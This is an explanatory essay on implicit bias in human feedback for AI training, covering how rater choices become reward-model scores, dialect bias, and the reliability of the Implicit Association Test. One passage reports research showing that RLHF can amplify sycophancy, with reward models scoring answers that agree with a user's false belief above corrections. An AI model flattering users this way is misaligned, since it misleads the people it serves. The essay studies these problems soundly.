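# Can implicit bias in human feedback be measured and corrected?

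## Human feedback, implicit bias and the argument for doubt

In AI training, human feedback consists of people's judgments of what a model has written. Most commonly, a developer shows a person, called a rater, two answers to the same question and asks which is better, then uses many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Developers want raters to respond to the quality of the answers, but raters may also respond to things unrelated to quality, without meaning to and perhaps without noticing.

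A rater might watch a short video and then choose between two answers about how many rings a woman in it was wearing. One answer begins "Of course, it's very likely it's" and the other begins "Fa sho, real likely it's". The second opening is in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. Both answers give the same number, so raters who cared only about accuracy should split about evenly. If 53 in 100 pick the standard-English answer, the dialect has influenced the result.

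The two openings come from an experiment in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025). In it, 498 speakers of African American English answered hard questions about two videos with help from two simulated assistants, one using that dialect and one using standard English. The assistants' suggestions broke off before the answer, so participants had only the phrasing to go on. Afterwards they chose the assistant they preferred. Those who had recognized the dialect favored the standard-English assistant by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the usual convention. They also accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12 standard deviations). These participants were not labeling training data, though their choice had the same form as a rater's. Some of them gave reasons that are hard to dismiss as bias, for instance that a machine speaking the dialect sounded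 like mockery.

Psychologists call this kind of unintended influence implicit bias, and they have spent almost thirty years trying to measure and reduce it. Their results are discouraging in several ways, and a skeptic can use them to argue that nobody can do much about implicit bias in human feedback. Whether that argument is right depends partly on how a rater's choice affects a model through training.

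### How a choice becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides it into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a model on example questions with good answers. Raters then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

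Each recorded choice, called a preference label, shows which of two answers a rater judged better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes how developers collect these labels. Raters often mark their choice on a graded scale, for example five points running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then recorded only which answer won. Most raters for the most popular models are now professionals, whom developers typically hire through data vendors and give long written instructions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it, so outsiders can seldom examine the labels behind a model.

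To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Training runs the formula backwards: it searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the fitted difference comes out close to 1. Only differences count, and adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

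Two equally good answers should get equal scores. If raters choose the one in standard English 53 percent of the time, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 in its favor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the same numbers for a different bias. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favor emotionally validating answers. In one of their examples, strained raters supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, which raises the overall rate by 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent. They offer a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, not a finding about any real model, but the arithmetic holds for any bias of that size.

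The last stage of training can amplify the effect of a score difference as small as 0.12. At the theoretical optimum, a score advantage of d multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. A model that was equally likely to write either version before this stage would then write the favored one about 77% of the time. How far real training goes in this direction has to be measured.

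Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result for one particular bias, raters' tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds with which raters choose the agreeing answer. If that average is positive, agreeing answers get a higher mean score than correcting ones, even with unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to match them exactly. Because the average uses log-odds, a few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement, so a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a biased reward. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had stated a wrong belief, agreeing answers had the higher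 mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

For dialect, there is also evidence from reward models, though it is harder to trace to the raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran 17 reward models on texts in mainstream English and on machine translations of the same texts into African American English. All 17 gave the translations lower scores on average. When the texts were in the dialect, the models were also about 4 percentage points less accurate, on average, at picking the answer that the benchmark marks as better. Results were mixed on pairs that people had written, mostly tweets, and slightly more models favored the dialect than mainstream English. Biased raters could produce this pattern, but so could awkward translation or a shortage of the dialect in the training data.

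### What "implicit" means

Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, define implicit bias as "the unintentional impact of social group information on behavior". Human feedback needs a slightly wider definition, in which implicit bias is the unintended influence of an irrelevant feature, such as a social group, on a person's judgment, whether or not the person notices it.

"Implicit" can mean unintended, uncontrolled or unnoticed, and people often confuse the three. A bias is unintended if the rater did not mean to let it in, as when she tries to judge accuracy but is swayed by dialect. It is uncontrolled if she cannot stop it even when she tries, say after a trainer has warned her about it. It is unnoticed if she could not report it. A rater may know that slang puts him off, wish that it didn't, and still mark the answer down. His bias is unintended and uncontrolled, but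 he has noticed it. Ratliff and Smith emphasize intention and control, and argue against making awareness the test, partly because it is nearly impossible to prove that someone is unaware of something. The distinction matters in practice because a warning might help a rater who has not noticed a bias but would do little for one who has noticed it and cannot stop.

A single label is not enough to show implicit bias. The rater who picked the standard-English answer may have thought the two answers equally good and picked one at random. That is random error, and he might pick the other next time. Or he may believe, and say when asked, that speakers of the dialect are less reliable. Psychologists can detect this open prejudice with an explicit measure, a questionnaire that asks people directly about their attitudes.

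The rater may also have a preference that he would stand by on reflection. One participant in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues disliked the idea of an AI using the dialect, especially if its programmer was not Black. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and across different wordings of the question, and it predicts what the person chooses. These signs help distinguish a preference from an answer the rater made up on the spot, but they are less useful for distinguishing it from a bias, which can be just as stable. Identifying a bias also requires deciding which features should not count, which is partly a question of values.

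The word "bias" is also ambiguous. Rater bias is a tendency in the person, which psychological tests are meant to measure. Label bias is a systematic effect of an irrelevant feature on the labels, whatever its cause in the rater. Each can occur without the other. A rater who strongly associates the dialect with ignorance may still produce unbiased labels if the task is to check sums. Raters with no such association may produce biased labels because they are following instructions to reward a "professional tone".

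Ratliff and Smith report a proposal by the psychologist Jan De Houwer to define implicit bias as biased behavior rather than as a hidden attitude. On that view, a hiring decision can be an instance of implicit bias without any test of the employer's attitudes, and the same would be true of a set of preference labels.

### Social groups and styles

Dialect is a sensitive feature because of who speaks it, but many of the best-documented biases in human feedback concern style and have no obvious link to any social group. Raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this from several preference datasets. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. *Flattery, Fluff,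 and Fog* (2025) links stylistic biases in reward models to features of their training labels.

It is not clear how far raters notice such influences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey did not cover, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual proxies for the qualities it did cover. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so at least some raters knew something about their own habits. The association with length also doesn't show that length is irrelevant to quality, since a longer answer may contain more.

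Psychologists built their tests to measure social bias. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task in which researchers infer associations from differences in response speed. By late 2023, visitors to the website of Project Implicit, a nonprofit research organization, had completed more than forty million IATs. The main results concern groups that differ in age, race, weight, disability or sexuality, and the scores don't directly measure a preference for long answers or bullet points. If the IAT performs poorly, that would therefore weaken attempts to find racial or gender bias in raters but have little effect on attempts to find style biases. Style may also be the easier problem. Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user.

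### Why more labels do not help

Raters' individual quirks average out in a large dataset if they are random. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) states the standard result for m raters drawn independently from a population in which a proportion p would choose answer A. If each rater gives one label, the share of labels for A is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1−p)/m. For p near one half, the typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a percentage point with 10,000.

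Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share. Suppose again that two answers are equally good and that the population splits 53 to 47 because of the dialect. With 100 labels, the 3-point lean is smaller than the typical error, so nobody could be sure it was there. With 10,000 labels, it is six times the typical error. The estimate has settled on p, which is what the population chooses, bias included, and more labels only make the wrong figure more certain. Opposite leans can cancel if about as many raters favor the dialect as disfavor it. A real dataset has few labels for any one pair, but the reward model averages in a similar way across all the pairs that differ in the same feature.

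Agreement between raters is not much of a safeguard either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in labels can distort later results even when raters agree closely. Raters who share a bias will tend to agree. They may also share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, their labels carry only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes that bias harder to estimate. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among raters of AI models, so the 0.1 is a guess.

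A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) had a similar result. Systems trained to predict human ratings performed fairly well when some ratings contained random noise, but worse when raters scored consistently too high or too low. Pairwise labels avoid the simplest form of this error, because a rater who scores every answer two points too high doesn't change the difference between any two answers. But the comparison is still distorted when the rater consistently overrates or underrates a feature that only one of the answers has.

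### The skeptical argument

A shared bias in the labels thus gets into the reward model, and collecting more labels from the same population will not remove it. The developer has to find it and correct it. The skeptic thinks this is impossible, for the following reasons:

1. Correcting implicit bias in human feedback requires measuring it in each rater.
2. The best psychological tests are too imprecise to measure it in an individual.
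3. Scores on these tests barely predict how people behave outside the test.
4. Interventions against implicit bias do not last, and they do not change behavior.
5. Therefore implicit bias in human feedback cannot be measured and corrected.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to rule out correcting for bias rater by rater, such as by rejecting the most biased applicants or giving their labels less weight. Premise 3 is a response to the objection that a developer could test each rater many times and average out the imprecision. Even a precise score would be useless if it had no bearing on the labels. Premise 4 applies to a developer who skips measurement and sends every rater on a training course.

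Premises 2 to 4 are empirical claims, and psychologists dispute parts of them. Ratliff and Smith, for example, regard the IAT as a valid and reliable measure of differences between individuals, though perhaps a noisier one than a questionnaire. They accept that the same person's score is likely to change between occasions.

Premise 1 is open to challenge even if the other three are true. A developer can measure bias in raters' choices without knowing its cause, just as a shopkeeper can test a scale with a known weight without taking it apart. The developer gives raters matched pairs, which are alike except for one feature, and counts the choices. If the pairs differ only in dialect and the standard-English version wins 53 percent of 10,000 comparisons, the labels favor it by about 3 percentage points over an even split, whatever the raters were thinking. Ratliff and Smith similarly suggest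 that a firm that has trained its staff in fair interviewing could check how far they now follow those practices, instead of relying on their IAT scores.

The direct route also has difficulties. Researchers can vary only the features they think of, and Lambert notes that biases such as sycophancy often fall outside the criteria that developers think to give their raters. It is also hard to write the same answer in two dialects without changing anything else. Finally, an effect of dialect on the labels is a bias only if dialect should not count, and the participants who found the machine's slang mocking would say it should.

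## How precisely the Implicit Association Test measures one person

The skeptic's second premise is that the best psychological tests are too imprecise to measure implicit bias in an individual. This premise mainly concerns the IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998 and which researchers have since used in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles. A lot of error in each person's score is tolerable when a researcher compares the averages of two large groups, but not when a company uses a particular rater's score to accept or reject her.

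### From key presses to a D score

A person taking the IAT sorts faces and words as they appear on a screen, pressing one key with the left hand or another with the right. In the race version, the faces are Black or White and the words have good or bad meanings. The test relies on the assumption that people sort faster when they already associate the two categories that share a key.

Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the standard procedure, which has 190 trials in seven blocks. For the race test it runs as follows:

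1. Faces only: White on the left key, Black on the right (20 trials).
2. Words only: good on the left, bad on the right (20 trials).
3. Faces and words in turn: White or good on the left, Black or bad on the right (20 trials).
4. The same as block 3 (40 trials).
5. Faces only, with the sides reversed: Black on the left, White on the right (30 trials).
6. Faces and words in turn: Black or good on the left, White or bad on the right (20 trials).
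7. The same as block 6 (40 trials).

Usually, half of the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order affects the result. If someone presses the wrong key, the clock keeps running until they press the right one, so mistakes count as slow responses.

Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) introduced the D score in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, where they compared several scoring formulas on data from an early public website. One problem they wanted to solve was that people who respond slowly tend to show larger differences in milliseconds, whatever their associations. The D score reduces this problem by dividing each person's difference by the variability of their response times.

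To compute the D score, a researcher keeps only the 120 trials in blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7 and drops any that took longer than ten seconds. She also excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are usually pressing keys without looking. She then averages the times in each block, subtracts block 3's average from block 6's and block 4's from block 7's, and divides each difference by the standard deviation of all the trials in that pair of blocks. The D score is the average of the two results.

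Here is an invented example with only four trials per block:

| Block | Sharing a key | Response times (milliseconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | White and good | 600, 700, 800, 1100 | 800 |
| 6 | Black and good | 650, 750, 900, 1300 | 900 |
| 4 | White and good | 550, 600, 720, 930 | 700 |
| 7 | Black and good | 560, 650, 760, 1030 | 750 |

Blocks 3 and 6 differ by 100 milliseconds, and their eight times have a standard deviation of 240.5 milliseconds, so the ratio is 100/240.5 = 0.416. Blocks 4 and 7 differ by 50 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 175.4, so the ratio is 0.285. The average of the two ratios is 0.35.

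Scores can run from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that the person was faster when White shared a key with good. For many years, Project Implicit told visitors that a score of 0.15 showed a weak bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one, so it would have described this person's bias as moderate. On the early website that Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji used, the corresponding labels followed a statistical convention for small, medium and large effects and were not tied to any particular amount of discrimination.

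The example also shows how a moment of hesitation can add noise to the score. If the last response in block 7 had taken 830 milliseconds instead of 1030, the averages of blocks 4 and 7 would have been equal and the D score would have fallen to 0.21, changing the result from a moderate bias to a weak one. In a real test, each response is one of 120 and matters much less, but there are also many more moments of hesitation.

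Researchers commonly use two alternatives to the IAT. In the affect misattribution procedure, participants briefly see a face and then judge whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant, and the researcher checks whether the face influenced the judgment. In evaluative priming, they see a face and then sort a word as good or bad, and the researcher checks whether the face sped up or slowed their sorting.

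### Reliability within a session and between sessions

Psychologists mainly assess the noise in a test by its internal consistency and its test-retest reliability. Internal consistency is how well different parts of one test agree. For the IAT, a researcher can score each half of a person's trials separately and see how closely the two scores correlate across many people. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the second.

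Greenwald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the IAT's internal consistency averaged .80 across 257 studies, which is respectable. Its test-retest reliability, however, averaged only .50 across 58 studies.

Together, these figures give a rough breakdown of the variance between people's scores on a given day. About 20 percent is noise within the session, which makes the two halves of the test disagree. About 50 percent is stable and would show up again on another day. The remaining 30 percent is consistent within the session but gone by the next one. It might come from the person's mood, something she has just seen, or how she approached the task that day.

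A longer test would therefore have a limited benefit. More trials reduce the noise within a session, but not the 30 percent of the variance that comes from changes between sessions. Even with unlimited trials in each session, the correlation between two sessions would rise only from .50 to about .63 (.50/.80).

In the meta-analysis that Greenwald and colleagues cite, retest correlations were about as high over the longest intervals as over two days or less. If people's attitudes were drifting steadily between the two tests, the correlation should fall as the interval grows. The pattern looks more like each person fluctuating around their own level.

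### The margin of error around one score

Test-retest reliability describes a whole group of people. To turn it into a margin of error for one person, psychologists use the standard error of measurement:

SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the reliability. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error is zero if the test is perfectly reliable (r = 1) and rises to the full SD if r is 0, in which case you could learn nothing about a person from their score.

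If the standard deviation of D scores is 0.4, an illustrative figure, and r is .5, the standard error is 0.4 × √0.5 = 0.28, and the interval extends 0.55 on either side of the score. For the person in the example, who scored 0.35, it runs from −0.20 to 0.90. In Project Implicit's old terms, she could have anything from a weak preference for Black people to a strong preference for White people.

This formula assumes that the test is equally precise for everyone, which is unlikely because some people respond more consistently than others. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (Cummins and Hussey, 2025) therefore estimates a separate margin of error for each person. It uses data that other researchers had collected from visitors to the Project Implicit website, who took tests about race, politics or self-esteem. Between 6,000 and 7,300 people took each of the six tests, which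 included the IAT, two shorter variants of it, affect misattribution and evaluative priming.

The method, called bootstrapping, works on one person's responses at a time. A computer draws trials at random from those the person completed, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set as large as the original. Some trials appear more than once in this set and others not at all. The computer calculates a score from this set, then repeats the process until it has 2,000 scores. If these scores are widely spread, the person's original score depended heavily on which trials they got.

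For the race IAT, Cummins and Hussey give the typical interval at each of Project Implicit's cut-offs:

| D score | Old label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 |

A person with a score of zero might have a moderate bias in either direction. A "moderate" score of 0.35 is about the lowest that shows a person has any bias at all, and that bias could be anywhere from almost none to strong. Cummins and Hussey estimate that an interval must be no wider than 0.3 to distinguish a weak bias from none, and no wider than 0.6 to distinguish a strong bias from a moderate one. The intervals in the table are between 0.58 and 0.76 wide, so only the one for strong scores meets the 0.6 limit and none meets the 0.3 limit. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback, which Cummins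 and Hussey welcome.

Switching to another test would not help, because the IAT was the best of the six tests both at showing that an individual's score differed from zero and at telling two people apart. The share of people whose scores it could distinguish from zero was 49 percentage points higher than for affect misattribution and 58 points higher than for evaluative priming.

These intervals are wide, but they are still too narrow for most practical purposes because they leave out change between days. The computer redraws trials from a single sitting. If the person was tired or had just watched an upsetting news report, that affected the whole sitting and therefore all 2,000 sets. The interval shows only where her score might have fallen with different trials on the same occasion. The standard error formula gives nearly the same interval if r is the internal consistency of .80 instead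 of the retest correlation. For a score of 0.35, that interval is 0.00 to 0.70. Judging what the person is like in general requires the wider interval given by the retest correlation, from −0.20 to 0.90.

### Screening a thousand raters

A data vendor might give a race IAT to 1,000 applicants for work as raters and reject the 100 with the highest scores. If it had tested the same applicants a week later, it would have rejected mostly different people. With normally distributed scores and a retest correlation of .5, only about 32 of the original 100 would be rejected again. The other 68 would pass, and 68 applicants who passed the first time would be rejected instead.

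Choosing applicants at random on both days would produce an overlap of about 10, so the scores do contain some information. A questionnaire with a retest correlation of, say, .75 would produce an overlap of about 51, but applicants who want the job can easily give the answers they think the vendor wants.

The benefit to the vendor would also be small. If the standard deviation is 0.4, removing the top tenth lowers the average score of the remaining raters by about 0.08 on the day of the test. If those 900 raters took the test again, about half of that reduction would disappear, because many of the people removed had scored unusually high for them and many who stayed had scored unusually low. The vendor would have turned away a tenth of its applicants to lower the average D score by about 0.04, which is useful only if it leads to less biased labels.

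Greenwald and colleagues note that people's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than later ones. Other things being equal, the vendor would therefore reject newcomers at a higher rate than applicants who had already taken the test on a public website.

The obvious remedy is to test each person several times and take the average. Medical researchers do this with blood pressure, which also varies from one reading to the next. If two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests has a reliability of

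kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = .5, the formula gives a reliability of .67 with two tests, .80 with four and .89 with eight. The last figure matches the reliability Greenwald and colleagues report for the average of eight IATs that people took over two years in a study of associations with alcohol. They consider this more than sufficient for judging a single person. In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2022) had 960 people take the same IAT several times, in one session or over several. They concluded that a single test is inadequate for estimating a person's lasting bias. Averaging several tests roughly doubled the variance that the scores shared with explicit measures.

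Premise 2 is therefore true of a single IAT but too strong as a claim about what psychologists can do. A vendor that tested its applicants on eight occasions would get a fairly precise score for each. But if it repeated all eight tests, about a third of the hundred people it rejected would be replaced by others. Testing this often would also be expensive for a job with high turnover, and it would give applicants plenty of time to learn how the test works.

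### A noisy trait or a passing state

The IAT's low retest correlation can mean either that the test measures a stable trait badly or that it accurately measures a state that changes between tests. If bias is a stable trait, a vendor can eventually identify the raters who have more of it by testing them repeatedly. If it is mostly a passing state, a rater's score in March is of little use for predicting her bias when she compares answers in June, and the vendor might do better to change her working conditions.

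Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, argue for paying more attention to situations. They try to explain why implicit bias is widespread and robust on average while individuals' scores are unstable. In their view, a score reflects how easily a link such as that between "Black" and "bad" comes to mind during the test, which depends partly on the person and partly on her surroundings. Vuletich and Payne, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Bias of Crowds*, compare implicit bias to a wave in a stadium, which keeps going even though each fan stands up only for a moment.

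Part of their evidence comes from a study in which 4,842 students at 18 American universities took a race IAT and then took it again within a few days. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, report that individual scores on the two occasions correlated at only .25. The average scores of the 18 campuses correlated at .72. Students moved up and down a great deal, while the campuses kept roughly the same order. (The figure of .25 is probably low for an IAT. The students took a shortened version with 64 combined trials instead of 120, and shorter tests are noisier.)

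It may seem odd that unstable scores can have stable averages, but this follows from how errors add up. Some students score too high on a given day and others too low, and in a large group most of these errors cancel. Suppose that the variance of individual scores is 1, of which 0.75 is noise, 0.24 is stable differences between students on the same campus and 0.01 is differences between campuses. The retest correlation for individuals is the stable share, 0.24 + 0.01 = .25. In the average of n students, the noise and the differences between students both shrink by a factor of n, but the differences between campuses do not shrink at all:

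retest correlation of averages = (0.01 + 0.24/n) / (0.01 + 0.24/n + 0.75/n)

With 250 students per campus, this comes to .79, so differences between campuses that account for one percent of the variance are enough to make the averages about as stable as the real ones. If the campuses did not differ, the 0.01 would be zero and the averages would be no more stable than individual scores. Vuletich and Payne confirmed this by randomly assigning the students to imaginary campuses, which reduced the correlation between the averages to about the level for individuals.

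Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, agree that averaging alone can make group scores stable, but they think this undermines the case for attributing bias to situations, because stable scores then don't show that bias belongs to groups. They prefer to treat implicit bias as a characteristic of individuals that tests measure with substantial error. To illustrate this, they sorted IAT scores from Project Implicit by day of the week. Average scores were slightly higher on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and this pattern had a retest correlation of .95. Yet the day of the week explained only about 0.01 percent of the variance in individual scores, while a person's own earlier score explained about 6 percent. They argued that the stable pattern across days therefore does not show that implicit bias is mainly a property of weekdays.

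Payne and colleagues argued that if discrimination in a country of hundreds of millions were slightly more common on Sundays, and average scores predicted it, that could matter a good deal. This is a reasonable defense of studying averages, but it doesn't answer the objection that the effect on any one person can be negligible even when the average is very stable.

In a simulation they called an expulsion program, Connor and Evers also removed the highest-scoring students from campuses with high averages and the lowest-scoring students from campuses with low ones. The campus averages became less stable. From this they inferred that the stability had depended on individuals. Payne and colleagues replied that a student's score can be stable because her surroundings are stable. Someone who walks past a Confederate monument every day may score a little higher each time she takes the test, and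 removing her also removes part of the campus's effect.

The two sides now agree on most of the facts. Both accept that people differ, that situations have some effect and that a single individual score is mostly noise. Payne and colleagues also clarified that they meant that averages for situations are more reliable than individual scores and more closely related to other measures, not that situations vary more than individuals do. Few students changed campus between the two tests, so the campus data cannot show how much of an individual's stability comes from her character and how much from living in the same place.

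Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, combined six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people had taken the race IAT twice, at intervals ranging from within a single browser session to two years. They analyzed the responses with models that separate the processes behind each key press. In one of these, the quad model, an association may come to mind, the person may work out which key is correct, and she may suppress the association if it points to the wrong key. If no association comes to mind and she cannot work out the correct key, she guesses. The pattern of a person's errors across the blocks gives an estimate of how often each process occurs.

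The ability to work out the correct key was fairly stable, with a correlation of about .52 between the two occasions. The associations the IAT is meant to measure were much less stable, with correlations of .32 for the link between White and good and .10 for the link between Black and bad. Part of the consistency in a person's responses therefore comes from their skill at the task.

To test whether the associations had changed or were hard to measure, Elder and colleagues simulated responses from each person's estimates and checked whether the model could recover the original values. The original and recovered values correlated at .87 for working out the correct key but at .59 for the associations. The second figure was below their preset minimum of .70, so they could not rule out noise. In the largest dataset, with 1,240 people, recovery of the associations was good (.78 to .83), but their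 stability was still only .10 to .14. Elder and colleagues took this as a sign that associations depend on context. However, these people took both tests during one visit to a website, so their associations would have had to change within a single sitting. The results also may not apply to the D score, which depends mainly on speed, because the models use only errors.

The evidence best fits a mixture of lasting differences between people and passing states. The long-run stability of averaged IATs is hard to explain unless people differ in some lasting way, whether because of their character or their surroundings. The 30 percent of the variance that is consistent within a session but gone by the next suggests that passing states also affect scores. The distinction matters little to a vendor using a single test. Even if every applicant has a perfectly stable level of bias, a retest correlation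 of .5 means that only about 47 of the 100 people with the highest scores are truly among the 100 most biased.

### Measuring a pool of raters

A vendor can measure its raters as a group even if it cannot rank them individually. If individual D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average for 1,000 raters has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.025. If the vendor recruited 1,000 raters in each of two countries and the two groups' true averages differed by 0.05, the test would usually detect the difference.

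Averaging scores does not remove an error they share, and the same is true of preference labels. One such error may be in the zero point. Researchers normally take a D score of zero to mean that a person has no preference. According to Greenwald and colleagues, critics led by Blanton argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation higher, and that the test overstates the proportion of people with a preference for White people by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues defend the usual reading with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. It tested a prediction about how people's associations with themselves and with social groups fit together, which should hold only if zero means no preference. The meta-analysis put the neutral point within 0.05 of zero.

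If the critics were right, a pool of raters with an average score of 0.30 would be only about 0.10 above neutral, and testing more raters would not reveal the mistake. The difference between two pools would stay the same, because the same error would apply to both.

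## Whether people are unaware of their biases

A questionnaire is cheaper than an IAT, and a data vendor could give one to every rater in a few minutes. The usual argument for the IAT is that people cannot report biases they don't know they have. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) recalls that the test's leading proponents once described it as a window into "a region of the mind that is inaccessible to question-asking methods". They have since become more cautious. Greenwald and Lai (2020) define "implicit" as "indirectly measured", which leaves open how much people know about their own biases.

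Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, distinguish being unaware of an attitude, of its causes in the person's surroundings, and of its effects on behavior. A rater may not know that he dislikes African American English. He may know that he dislikes it but not that he picked this up from a teacher who corrected it. Or he may know both and still not notice that the dislike decided his choice between two answers. Gawronski and Corneille found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of any of the three.

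Where a rater's attitude came from matters least to a developer, because the label is the same regardless. Asking raters about their attitudes is worthwhile only if they know them, and their explanations are less trustworthy if they don't notice how those attitudes affect their labels. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) proposes reserving the term "implicit bias" for effects that the person does not notice. An IAT score usually doesn't fit that definition, since most people taking the test soon realize that one of the pairings is harder for them.

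### Predicting one's own scores

Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) tested whether people know the attitudes behind their IAT scores by asking them to predict the scores. For each of five pairs of groups, participants predicted on a seven-point scale which group they would react to more positively and by how much. The pairs were Black and White people, Asian and White people, Latino and White people, celebrities and ordinary people, and children and adults. Participants then took all five IATs. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick report that the median correlation between a participant's predictions and scores was about .65. Accuracy did not depend on whether participants had taken an IAT before or on how much the experimenters told them about the test.

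The researchers calculated this correlation separately for each person, from five predictions and five scores. It is high if the person expected the most bias on the tests where they showed the most, even if all their predictions were too mild. Perhaps so many people are surprised by their results because they know which groups they favor but would have described as slight what Project Implicit used to call a "strong" preference.

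*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all run or closely supervised by the original author. The average correlation, corrected for its skewed distribution, was .56. It was .61 in laboratory studies and .37 in online studies, which are probably the better guide to raters working remotely.

Other studies have extended the result beyond attitudes to social groups and beyond the IAT. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people could predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes. Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, reported accurate predictions for two other popular implicit measures. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) found that predictions remain accurate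 across different measures and ways of asking for them.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

Participants might predict the pattern of their IAT scores well without knowing anything about themselves. Most people's scores favor White people over Black people and children over adults, so participants who assumed they were like everyone else would get much of the pattern right.

In *Awareness and Calibration*, Goedderz and Hahn (2024) checked this by replacing each person's predictions with those of another randomly chosen person from the same sample. They repeated the random pairing 1,000 times, using data from 359 people in Germany who had done the task with social groups. They also ran a new version with 105 people, using IATs that compared bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. Tastes in baked goods vary more from person to person, so knowing what most people like is less useful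 for predicting one's own scores. The table shows how strongly predictions and scores were related on average, with 1 being a perfect relationship.

| | Social groups | Baked goods |
|---|---|---|
| Own predictions alone | .52 | .41 |
| A stranger's predictions alone | .42 | .20 |
| Own predictions, with the stranger's held constant | .43 | .39 |
| A stranger's predictions, with own held constant | .22 | .06 |

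For social groups, a stranger's predictions were almost as accurate as a person's own, so the correlation of .65 greatly overstates what people know about themselves in particular. But people's own predictions still added a good deal of information beyond the stranger's. For baked goods, the stranger's predictions were half as accurate as they were for social groups, while people's predictions about themselves lost much less accuracy.

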